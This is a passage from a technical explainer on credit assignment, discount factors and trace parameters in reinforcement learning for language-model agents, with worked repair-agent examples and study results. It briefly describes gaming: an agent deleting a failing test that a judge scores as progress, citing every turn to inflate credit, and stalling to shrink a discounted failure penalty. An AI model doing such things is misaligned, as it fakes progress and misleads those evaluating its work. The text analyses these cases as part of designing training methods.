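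V(Sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ)

and each call earns the change in V. A call that halves the remaining gap earns log 2, or 0.69, whether the gap falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.2 to 0.1. With plain log-probabilities, the first of these calls would earn ten times as much as the second.

TRACE also spreads credit over neighbouring turns, because a search may return only a link, which becomes useful when the agent opens it. Suppose the search leaves the gap unchanged, opening the page halves it, and the next call has no effect. Averaging each call's change with the next call's, without discounting, gives 0.35 to both the search and the call that opens the page.

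TRACE adds this credit to GRPO's advantage and keeps the outcome reward. Like IGPO, it doesn't subtract the final value, so training also rewards the agent for making the correct answer likely. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.2 to 35.6 per cent and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4 to 42.6 per cent. These gains are over untrained agents, so they combine the effect of TRACE's credit with that of reinforcement learning as a whole.

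### Judging turns in hindsight

Once an episode is over, a language model can look back and judge which turns mattered. HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, introduced, has the agent's own model do this without writing a verdict. It works in four steps:

1. Add the successful final state to the model's prompt and measure how probable each of the agent's past actions now is, averaged per token.
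2. Divide each action's probability by the average over the episode, and limit the result to a fixed range.
3. Multiply this ratio by the discounted outcome to get a value for each turn, then normalise the values over the group.
4. Add the normalised value to the GRPO advantage with a fixed weight, setting negative values to zero in successful episodes.

Hindsight credit assignment, the theory behind the method, instead divides an action's probability given the outcome by its probability without that knowledge. An action therefore gets extra credit only if knowing the outcome makes it more likely. HCAPO replaces the denominator with an average across actions, which can favour routine ones. Suppose the repair agent's five actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 given the outcome, and 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 without it. The original ratio for finding the bug, the third action,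 is 3, the highest in the episode. HCAPO divides by the average of the first five probabilities, 0.62, which gives finding the bug a ratio of 0.97 and reading the failing test, which the agent would have done anyway, a ratio of 1.45.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised GRPO's success rate from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 per cent on WebShop. Also spreading credit over adjacent turns raised the ALFWorld rate to 96.9 per cent. Without that addition, Tan and colleagues report gains about as large as GiGPO's. The method has to score existing text again but generates no new episodes. It can't distinguish between turns in a failed episode, because it multiplies every value by an outcome of zero.

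#### Revising a belief turn by turn

AgentOPSD compares each action with itself, as the original theory requires. In Li (2026), *AgentOPSD*, the extra information is a written skill, a short description of useful subgoals and actions for the task, which the agent sees only during training. The evidence from a turn is

eₖ = log [ π(aₖ | history, skill) / π(aₖ | history) ]

The method starts with the group's success rate as the estimated probability that the episode will succeed. It converts that probability to log-odds, adds the evidence from each turn, and converts the result back to a probability. A turn's importance is the change it makes to the estimated probability.

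Suppose the evidence from the repair episode's five turns is 0.4, 0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and older evidence doesn't fade. The belief rises from 0.50 to 0.60, stays there for the irrelevant file, and then rises to 0.80, 0.87 and 0.89. Finding the bug raises the belief by 0.20. The edit's evidence is half as strong, but it raises the belief by only 0.07, about a third as much, because success already looked likely. AgentOPSD uses these changes in belief to enlarge or shrink the GRPO advantage within fixed limits, but never reverses its sign.

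On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model with a running belief reached 89.1 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for GRPO. StepOPSD, which scores turns separately, reached 88.4 per cent, so the running belief added little at this size. The difference was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, at 84.4 against 73.4 per cent.

#### Asking a judge for labels

A separate model can also label each turn. Zhong and colleagues propose ProCAP, in which a frozen judge model gives every turn three labels, for whether it respected the task's requirements, used the available information properly, and made progress. Fixed rules turn the labels into credit. Progress adds 0.5 and good use of information adds 0.3, while a step backwards or a misuse of information subtracts 0.6. If the labels for progress and information are both positive or both negative, only the stronger one counts. Breaking a core requirement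 caps the turn's credit at −0.9.

The cap matters when a turn both helps and does harm. If the repair agent deletes a failing test, the judge may record progress because more of the remaining tests pass, but the violation still lowers the credit to −0.9. In one of the paper's own examples, an agent had to remove a song from every playlist but overlooked one it had already seen. The deletion earned +0.5 and the oversight −0.6, totaling −0.1.

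Zhong and colleagues centre this credit within the group and add it to the outcome advantage. The agent therefore still gets a signal when every episode fails, although it then learns what the judge prefers. ProCAP beat GRPO by an average of 4.1 points over three sets of agent tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, and by 9.9 points with a 9-billion-parameter one. It calls the judge once per turn, or 20 times for the four repair episodes.

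#### Checking the agent's own citations

The agent can also name the turns that mattered. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents that summarise their history when it gets too long, and requires each summary to cite the turns with important evidence. An agent could defeat the purpose by citing every turn, so the method compares citations across the group. In a successful episode, a cited turn gets more weight, and more still if at least two successful episodes and no failed ones cite a similar turn. It gets no extra weight if failed episodes cite it too. A turn that only failed episodes cite can receive a larger penalty.

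On BrowseComp-Plus, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Self-Credit scored 37.0 points higher than its untrained version and 8.5 points higher than the best competing training method. Reinforcement learning without Self-Credit therefore produced most of the improvement. The 8.5-point difference is about seven of the test set's 83 questions.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on whether developers can restore the environment, whether states recur, whether a reliable judge or reference answer exists, and how much computation is available. It also depends on whether most groups contain only failures, since several methods then have nothing to divide among the turns.

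| Condition | Method to try | Extra work for four repair episodes | Signal if all four fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment can be restored, but the budget is fixed | Tree-GRPO | Snapshots; six episodes for the price of four | Only if a branch succeeds |
| The environment can be restored and computation is plentiful | VinePPO | 320 turns to value every state | If some continuations succeed |
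| States recur | GiGPO, with AdaStep's or GACA's weights | Almost none | No |
| Programs can detect subgoals | BEACON | Writing the checks | Yes, if some episodes reach a subgoal |
| Many old episodes are available | A critic over turns, as in ArCHer | Training another model | Yes, if its predictions change between turns |
| A reference answer exists | TRACE | Scoring the answer after every turn | Yes |
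| Written skills or successful episodes exist | AgentOPSD or HCAPO | Scoring the agent's actions again | No |
| A judge is reliable | ProCAP | 20 judge calls | Yes |

Zhang recommends checking how well an environment can be restored by repeating supposedly identical branches and measuring how much their results differ. If two sets of continuations from the same snapshot have success rates as far apart as those from different turns, the estimates are too noisy to use. For code repair in a container, a tree is a sensible first choice, and developers can reserve extra continuations for turns they suspect are decisive.

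Developers can check whether states recur in the logs of an existing GRPO run. The useful measure is the share of turns at which at least two episodes reached the same state, took different actions and got different returns. If every episode took the same action in a recurring state, comparing them can't show which action is better. In a repository, episodes are likely to share states while agents read files and unlikely to once they have made different edits, so GiGPO would mainly help with finding the bug.

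When neither condition holds, the remaining methods depend on a model's score for each turn, which may not measure what the turn caused. The model's scores should at least agree with people's on a sample of turns that includes good steps from failed episodes and wasted steps from successful ones. A poor score does less damage in methods that only rescale the outcome advantage, such as AgentOPSD, because it can't reverse the direction of an update. In ProCAP, TRACE and BEACON it can, so these methods need closer supervision, but unlike the rescaling methods, they can learn from a group of episodes that all failed.

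Published scores are a poor basis for choosing between methods from different papers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scores 86.7 per cent on ALFWorld in the original experiments and 93.29 per cent in a later framework that shows the agent more of its history. This 6.6-point difference is larger than BEACON's lead over GiGPO. A fair test runs the candidate method and plain GRPO on the same tasks with the same total number of generated turns, including continuations and branches. It also counts the compute used by any critic or judge.

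## Setting how far back credit reaches

Generalized advantage estimation multiplies later errors by powers of γλ, where γ is the discount factor and λ is the trace parameter, so lowering either one weakens the direct effect of the final reward on early turns. Changing γ can also change which policy is best, because γ is part of the objective, whereas λ affects only how the algorithm estimates advantages for a given objective.

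### How the discount factor changes the best policy

Suppose a repair agent can choose between two routes. A quick patch takes 3 turns and passes the tests 60 per cent of the time. A careful investigation takes 20 turns and passes 80 per cent of the time. If the reward is multiplied by γ for every turn, the quick patch is worth 0.6γ³ and the investigation is worth 0.8γ²⁰.

| γ per turn | Quick route | Careful route |
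|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The routes have equal discounted return when γ¹⁷ = 0.75, or γ ≈ 0.983. At γ = 0.95, even perfect training produces an agent that takes the quick route and fails twice as often as necessary. More data or a better critic won't correct this, because the quick route is the best policy for the discounted objective.

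Preferring speed is reasonable when delay does real harm, but turns can differ greatly in cost. Wu, Wang and Yao designed a tool-selection task in which a correct answer earns δ^C, where δ is the discount and C is the total cost of the tool calls. A cheap lookup therefore reduces the reward less than an expensive one, although each takes one turn.

### Discounting by turn or by token

A factor of 0.999 per token compounds to about 0.61 over a 500-token turn and to less than 0.0001 over 20 such turns. A factor of 0.99 per turn is equivalent to about 0.99998 per token at that turn length.

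The difference is larger in real episodes. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. A final reward discounted back to the start of such an episode keeps 53 per cent of its value with a factor of 0.99 per turn, but only about 10⁻⁵⁷ of it with a factor of 0.999 per token.

Discounting by token also penalises long turns. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a 100-token turn multiplies the final reward by 0.90 and a 2,000-token turn by 0.14. The agent can therefore gain by reasoning less before it edits the code, even if the number of turns stays the same. Setting γ = 1 gives the same return whether the algorithm counts turns or tokens, which makes it the safest setting when the developers care only about success.

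### A discount in a deployed research agent

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), the laboratory's own account of a web research agent it released that June, describes a discount meant to encourage shorter searches. In a correct episode of T steps with outcome reward r, step i receives

r · γ^(T−i)

Early steps therefore receive more reward in a shorter correct episode than in a longer one. Moonshot doesn't state the value of γ. The agent averages 23 reasoning steps per task. In a correct episode of that length, the first step would receive 0.32 of the outcome reward if γ were 0.95 and 0.80 if it were 0.99.

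Moonshot applied the discount only to correct episodes. If failures had a reward of −1 and were also discounted, with γ = 0.95 per turn, the penalty would be 0.86 for a failure after 3 turns and 0.36 for one after 20. An agent that was likely to fail could then reduce its penalty by stalling.

The discount shortens episodes but doesn't identify which steps were useful. It gives 0.86 to opening the irrelevant file in the five-turn repair episode at γ = 0.95, 0.90 to finding the bug and 1 to submitting. Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI reports no comparison run without the discount, so how much the discount contributed to that gain is unknown.

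### Turn limits as hidden discounts

A turn limit gives full value to a success within the limit and none to a later one. With a limit of 15 turns, the careful route never finishes, so the quick route is best even at γ = 1.

A turn limit equal to the careful route's average length can also favour the quick route. Suppose the careful route's successes are spread evenly over turns 15 to 25. A limit of 20 turns allows only six of those eleven finishing times, which lowers the careful route's success rate from 80 to 44 per cent. The careful route is better than the quick one only if the limit is at least 23 turns.

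The context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, can be a tighter limit than the turn count. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed their coding agents 300 turns and 128,000 tokens. At the roughly 2,000 tokens per turn in Zhang's example, the context would fill after about 62 turns, so raising the turn limit would have no effect.

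Moonshot found that a research agent without memory management could exceed its context limit within 10 steps. Letting the agent discard unneeded documents extended episodes to more than 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with memory management used 30 per cent more steps and performed better. Developers should therefore log which limit ended each episode, since a large share of cut-off episodes is a sign that the limit is affecting what the policy learns.

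The history also needs to show how much of the agent's budget remains. A careful investigation may be the best choice with 40 turns left and a poor one with 5, and without this information neither the agent nor the critic can distinguish the two cases. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes any remaining turn or token budget in the state for its analysis.

### What the trace parameter changes

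With an exact critic, λ changes the noise in the advantages but not their average. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent chooses each route half the time, so its expected success rate is 0.7. At every λ, the average advantage is +0.1 for choosing the careful route and −0.1 for choosing the quick one. Lowering γ to 0.95 reverses these signs, even with an exact critic.

With an untrained critic, λ acts like a discount. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere and γ is 1, a turn followed by k more turns has an advantage of λᵏR. At λ = 0.95 per turn, the average advantage of the first turn is 0.54 on the quick route and 0.30 on the careful route, so training favours the quick route at first. This bias disappears as the critic learns, but the bias from γ is permanent.

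However, the critic may never learn if it relies on the same weak signal. Most PPO software for language models applies λ at every token. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later has a direct weight of about 0.006, and any other information about it must come through the critic's predictions. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, they consist almost entirely of its own earlier predictions.

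### Training the critic on the full return

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote long solutions to math problems. With λ = 0.95, PPO made the solutions much shorter, and accuracy fell.

They traced part of the failure to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions rose along each solution, which made its errors positive. Early tokens accumulated more of these errors than late ones, so training favoured early tokens and the solutions became shorter.

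Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes. Before reinforcement learning starts, it trains the critic on solutions from a fixed copy of the model until the predictions are accurate. During training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual outcome at every token, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages to make them less noisy. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, with solutions limited to about 8,000 tokens.

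| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.90 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

GRPO scored 35.8 per cent at the same length. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8 per cent and GRPO 38.9.

The results show clearly that the policy's λ should be below 1, but they are weaker evidence about the critic's. Yuan and colleagues also report a run without separate settings for the two, which scored 29.4 per cent. It matches the last row of the table on three of the four reported measures, so it probably used λ = 1 for both. If so, the drop from 41.9 per cent comes from noisier advantages for the policy, and the run doesn't test a critic trained at λ = 0.95.

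### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ per token reaches back the same number of tokens in a short answer and a long one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, ByteDance, instead set the policy's λ from the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on then add up to about αl, so the reach grows in proportion to the response length l. With the paper's α of 0.05, a 10,000-token response has a λ of 0.998 and a reach of about 500 tokens.

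VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 without the length rule and 33 without separate λs for critic and policy. It scored 11 without pretraining the critic, and plain PPO scored 5. A good critic mattered even more than the choice of λ, which fits the formula because the final reward's direct weight on the first token of a long response is about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. With α = 0.05 this is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so nearly all the information about the outcome still reaches the early tokens through the critic.

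Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the complete VAPO recipe, whose code is not public. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reimplemented it with a 4-billion-parameter model, which improved quickly but levelled off after about 200 steps as the randomness of its outputs fell too fast. Keeping only VAPO's length rule gave better results.

Hou and colleagues also saw standard VAPO collapse, but they kept the length rule in their own method, SAO, and raised α to 1.5, which gives the first token a direct weight of about 0.51. SAO trains the critic with λ = 1 and updates it twice for every policy update. It also skips the environment's tokens when it computes advantages, linking the last token of each agent turn directly to the first token of the next. Without this step, a 2,000-token test log would multiply the trace by another 0.14 even at λ = 0.999.

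SAO raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. GRPO with the same clipping reached 27.0 per cent. The comparison changes the whole algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of λ. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its agent training.

### Counting λ in turns

Another solution is to use a turn-level critic and apply λ once per turn. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a token-level critic has to learn two very different kinds of transition, because the history grows by one token within a response but by a whole block of tool output between responses. Computing the critic's errors by turn takes no more compute than doing so by token.

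*Multiscale Policy Optimization* provides evidence that turns are a natural unit. In 2,048 episodes from a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's predictions within an episode. Its method, MPO, uses λ = 0.80 between turns and 0.95 between tokens, which gives reaches of about five turns and twenty tokens. It combines the two estimates as

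A = A_turn + β · (A_token − average of A_token over the turn)

The turn estimate sets the average credit for a response, and the token estimate only redistributes credit within it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, MPO scored 48.1 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. Without the token estimate, it scored 41.8 per cent, close to ordinary PPO's 40.9 per cent, although MPO also changes how the policy update is computed. Changing the λ used between turns had a smaller effect, with scores of 47.5 per cent at 0.60 and 46.4 per cent at 0.85. Each setting had one run, so these differences don't establish 0.80 as the best value.

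*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination but trains separate turn and token predictions. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban with a sparse reward, token-level PPO solved 35.4 per cent of puzzles, Turn-PPO 78.1 and VETTA 84.9. VETTA sets both γ and λ to 0.95 per turn, so its turn-level advantages would favour the quick route in the repair example.

The next table compares the direct weight of the final reward under these settings. We assume that each turn has 500 tokens and that, for the length rules, l counts all the tokens the agent writes.

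| Setting for the policy's advantages | Third turn of 5 | First turn of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 per token | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Length rule, α = 0.05 (VAPO) | 0.0003 | practically 0 |
| Length rule, α = 1.5 (SAO) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| λ = 0.80 per turn (MPO) | 0.64 | 0.00002 |
| γ = λ = 0.95 per turn (VETTA's turn part) | 0.81 | 0.007 |

MPO's setting suits the search agent in that analysis, whose episodes averaged eight turns. With the same setting, credit for the first turn of a 50-turn episode would depend almost entirely on the critic.

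The evidence on the best unit is mixed. Hou and colleagues found that valuing whole steps worked worse than valuing tokens. This may be because their λ carries credit far back, which removes the main weakness of token-level estimates. Chen and colleagues got conflicting results on WebShop. With a critic trained on a single unit, agents succeeded on 68.0 per cent of tasks using turn-level advantages and 44.8 per cent using token-level ones. With a critic trained on both units, they succeeded on 59.8 per cent using turn-level advantages and 67.4 per cent using token-level ones.

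### What shaping can and cannot repair

Potential-based shaping can make up for a critic that hasn't yet learned to carry the outcome back to early turns, but not for a γ that is too low. Shaping with the learner's own γ subtracts the same starting potential, Φ(s₀), from the return of every policy, so whichever route was better under that γ stays better, even if the potential is a perfect estimate of the chance of success.

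Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a reward that does compensate for a shorter horizon. It requires a heuristic h(s), a guess at the long-run value of each state under the original γ. The learner then uses

reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), discount factor: λγ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the discount factor removes part of the future from the objective, and the added reward puts the heuristic's estimate of that part back. If h is the true optimal value V*, the two parts add up to r + γV*(s′), so the best action is the same at every λ.

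In the repair example, suppose the original γ is 1, λ is 0.95, and, until the episode ends, h equals the chosen route's chance of success. On the careful route, every turn before the last gets a reward of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the last gets 0.80 on average. Discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn, these rewards add up to exactly 0.80.

| Objective | Quick route | Careful route |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.60 | 0.80 |
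| γ = 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| γ = 0.95 with potential-based shaping, Φ(s₀) = 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Discount factor 0.95 with the heuristic reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |

This method gives up policy invariance, because the heuristic rewards don't cancel. Cheng and colleagues prove that if h is within ε of V*, apart from a constant, the resulting loss is at most

ε · (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

in addition to any loss from imperfect training. For an original γ of 0.99 and a learner's discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 25ε. Overestimates are especially risky because they pay the agent to stay in states that look promising.

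A small example in the paper shows that the heuristic should rank states correctly, even if its values are too low. An agent in a row of ten cells could take a small reward nearby or accept a loss on the way to a better result. Halving the discount factor made it take the nearby reward. Using the values of a random policy as the heuristic restored the best behaviour, but using those of the short-sighted policy did not, even though that policy earned more than the random one from the starting cell.

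Cheng and colleagues raise λ towards 1 during training, so that by the end the agent learns from the original objective. In simulated robot tasks, agents usually learned faster with this method than with the standard algorithm, while potential-based shaping often did worse than no shaping. They did not test language agents.

Developers who already use a critic can get much the same effect from generalized advantage estimation. If h is the critic's prediction V, the discounted sum of the heuristic rewards minus V(s) equals the advantage estimate with trace parameter λ. Developers can therefore reduce noise without making the objective short-sighted by keeping γ at the value the task calls for, usually 1, and lowering λ only for the policy.

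## Recognising and correcting short-sighted behaviour

An agent behaves short-sightedly when it passes up an action whose immediate drawbacks are smaller than its benefit to the final result. It may take the option that looks best at the moment, submit without checking, skip gathering information that would help later, or settle on its first approach and never reconsider it. The repair agent would do all of these if it edited the first suspicious line it saw and submitted without running the tests.

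The behaviour alone doesn't prove a fault, because looking further isn't always worth the cost. *Why wait?* (2026) gives an exact condition for a simple case. An agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option that always pays F and an untested one that always pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. The untested option is good with probability ψ, which is below F, and one try reveals which kind it is. With unlimited choices, trying it is worthwhile if

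F < ψ / (1 − γ + γψ)

Suppose F is 0.6 and ψ is 0.2. The try lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.4 and raises the expected reward of every later choice by 0.08. Without discounting, it is worthwhile if more than five choices follow. With unlimited choices, it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.83.

### Four causes

With no discounting (γ = 1), an outcome reward values every turn by its effect on the final result, so scoring complete outcomes does not by itself make an agent short-sighted. If reading the failing test raises the chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it raises the expected reward by 0.2, whether the tests run two turns later or fifty. Short-sighted behaviour has other causes, and each needs a different correction.

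**The objective discounts the future.** A low γ or a tight turn limit can make the short-sighted choice the best one under that objective, as in the example of the quick patch and the careful investigation. Developers then have to change the objective to correct the behaviour.

**Credit for early turns is too noisy.** The objective favours the patient choice, but the developers run too few episodes to distinguish that choice's effect from noise. More episodes or finer-grained credit assignment can fix this.

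**Step rewards encourage local progress.** If every newly passing test earns a reward, the agent may prefer a series of small patches to a redesign that first breaks some tests. Developers can remove the reward or replace it with differences in a potential function between successive states.

**The short-sightedness comes from the base model.** Reward can correct it only if the agent sometimes tries something else. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes a Gemini model choosing a shirt for a user in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had scored 25 and a T-shirt 50. The model never tried the tank top, which would have scored 75, because its reasoning dismissed it as "objectively the worst choice".

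### Greedy choices before and after reinforcement learning

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma2 models choose 50 times among several buttons with noisy payoffs. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 per cent. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25 per cent. The models had not yet trained on the task, so they must have inherited this tendency to stop exploring rather than learned it from the task's rewards.

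The researchers then asked the largest model to calculate the upper confidence bound (UCB) of each button, a standard score that adds a bonus for options with few tries, and to act on the result. The model identified the right button in its calculation 87 per cent of the time. Even when it did, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 per cent of the time and the right button only 21 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives the 58 per cent figure as 64 per cent. Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

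Reinforcement learning reduced the greediness. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points, despite falling early in training. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing each untried button raised coverage further, from 50 to 70 per cent. When a program tried every button once at the start, the largest model performed nearly as well as the UCB algorithm, so the model's main weakness was gathering information rather than using it.

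But low coverage isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 presses than the UCB algorithm did, although even the largest models tried only 45 per cent of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the short horizon, which leaves little time to benefit from exploring. Gemma2 dates from 2024, so the experiment explains a mechanism but doesn't show what current models can do.

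### What the planning proposition proves

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning is greedy by nature. Their first proposition concerns an agent that scores each action by how good it looks in the current state and takes the highest-scoring one. Whenever such an agent prefers one action to another, then for any amount M there is an environment where the preferred action earns nothing and the other earns M.

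The proof needs only two branches, shown here as choices for the repair agent with invented scores:

| First action | Score | Reward now | Reward on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the suspicious line | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the failing test | 0.4 | 0 | M |

The agent edits the line and earns 0. Since M can be any positive number, the loss has no upper limit. Keeping several partial plans, as beam search does, doesn't help if enough useless actions score higher than reading the test. An agent that simulates one step beyond its choice finds the reward M and reads the test.

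The proof fixes the scores first and then builds an environment where they fail, so it doesn't rule out learning better scores. If the repair agent sometimes reads the test, training on final outcomes makes it more likely to do so. An agent whose scores equalled the expected final return would choose correctly from the start. The proposition therefore applies to scores that ignore the future, and only experiments can show whether a model's reasoning also ignores it.

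Looking ahead has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that looks k steps ahead in an episode of H steps can lose at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. For 50 steps and a lookahead of three, that is 12 times the largest reward.

In the experiments, an agent answered questions by following links in a database of facts. Each database extract contained a path to the answer, but some first moves were traps that scored well locally and led away from the answer. The main analysis used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages across three question sets.

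| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest local score | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE is the paper's remedy. By default, the model proposes up to eight actions, the program simulates 16 futures up to three steps deep, and the model scores whole futures by comparing them. The agent takes the action whose futures score best on average, then plans again from the new state.

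The method in the first row takes the highest local score by design, so the table shows how much greedy selection lowers performance but not how often a model is greedy when it reasons freely. On ALFWorld, FLARE succeeded on 77.8 per cent of tasks and ordinary step-by-step prompting on 61.3 per cent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE's tree search. Training can therefore match explicit lookahead on some tasks, which counts against the claim that reasoning agents are necessarily greedy. FLARE also needs an environment that it can simulate or restore.

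### Correct beliefs and wrong actions

A model may know the relevant facts and still choose badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where the agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. It analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 episodes.

The researchers trained classifiers to read, from the agent's internal activations, what it appeared to believe about its position, the key and the door. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the agent took, both calculated under the estimated belief.

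The gap averaged 0.467 when the agent had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The agent's estimated beliefs became less precise as it reasoned, so more precise knowledge of the state doesn't explain the smaller gap. In three illustrative failures, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

In a subset of 1,276 decisions, the agent's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, but editing the text could still change the choice. Adding a sentence that said the second-choice action was correct made the agent switch to it every time when its confidence in its eventual action was below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that confidence was at least 95 per cent.

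The measure of value is weak because it predicted only 45.2 per cent of actions in unseen states after reasoning, with four actions to choose from. It also compares only the states one move away, so it can't show whether the model neglects more distant consequences. The study covers one model and one grid layout. Its practical lesson is that a correct diagnosis in an agent's log doesn't show that the agent will act on it.

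### Measurements on models from late 2026

The same problem appears in much stronger models. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, customers who received incomplete deliveries gradually ordered less over the following weeks. Across 859 runs, only three models earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a profit of $7,749, compared with $6,412 for the fixed rule and $10,795 for a program that followed expert practice.

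A closer analysis of nine models found 136 cases in which a model wrote down a demand forecast, and in 107 of them it then stocked less than 60 per cent of that forecast. The models linked falling orders to their own missed deliveries in 69 of the 323 runs where customers reacted to shortages. They protected all their customers within three days of noting the link in only 12 of those 69. Some had protected their customers from the start, so the low figure partly reflects good early decisions. The researchers selected tasks in which ignoring delayed effects hurt performance, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary work.

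For coding agents, poor checks are a bigger problem than missing ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 software requests, with each request building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 95 per cent of requests taken one at a time but only 51 per cent of the chains. They submitted work once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. The agents did not know that more requests would follow, so this isn't clear evidence that they were short-sighted.

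Agents also committed early in longer research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. In two projects with Claude Opus 4.8, the agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models have since replaced both, and two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents behave this way in general.

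### A test that varies only the delay

To find out whether delay itself causes the problem, developers can build pairs of tasks in which an early cost brings a later gain. The repair agent could face this test:

1. After reading the failing test, the agent can submit a ready-made patch that passes 60 per cent of the time or start a diagnostic that leads to one that passes 80 per cent of the time.
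2. The diagnostic adds 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 turns. The success rates, tools and total text stay the same, and the turn limit is well above the longest delay. The added turns offer no choices, for example because the agent is only waiting for a test run to finish.
3. In a control version, the diagnostic takes just as long but also leads to a 60 per cent patch. An agent that starts it equally often in both versions is following a habit.
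4. One version of the prompt states the delays and success rates, and another leaves the agent to find them in past records. If the agent chooses well only in the first, it has trouble finding or using the information, and its preference for early rewards is not the main problem.
5. Developers run the base model and several saved versions from training, about 100 times per setting, which keeps the standard error of each measured share to 5 points or less.

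The control version is necessary because behaviour can change for unrelated reasons. In the wholesaler simulation, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection of customers by 13.2 points over the later part of the runs in which customers reacted to shortages. Protection rose even more, by 25.6 points, in the matched normal runs, so the increase is not evidence that the model learned from consequences.

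*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a simpler template, in which an agent can take 1 point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for 2. But an agent that takes the point by accident on 3 per cent of steps would reach the end only 54 per cent of the time. Having the agent choose just once, at the start, avoids mistaking such slips for impatience.

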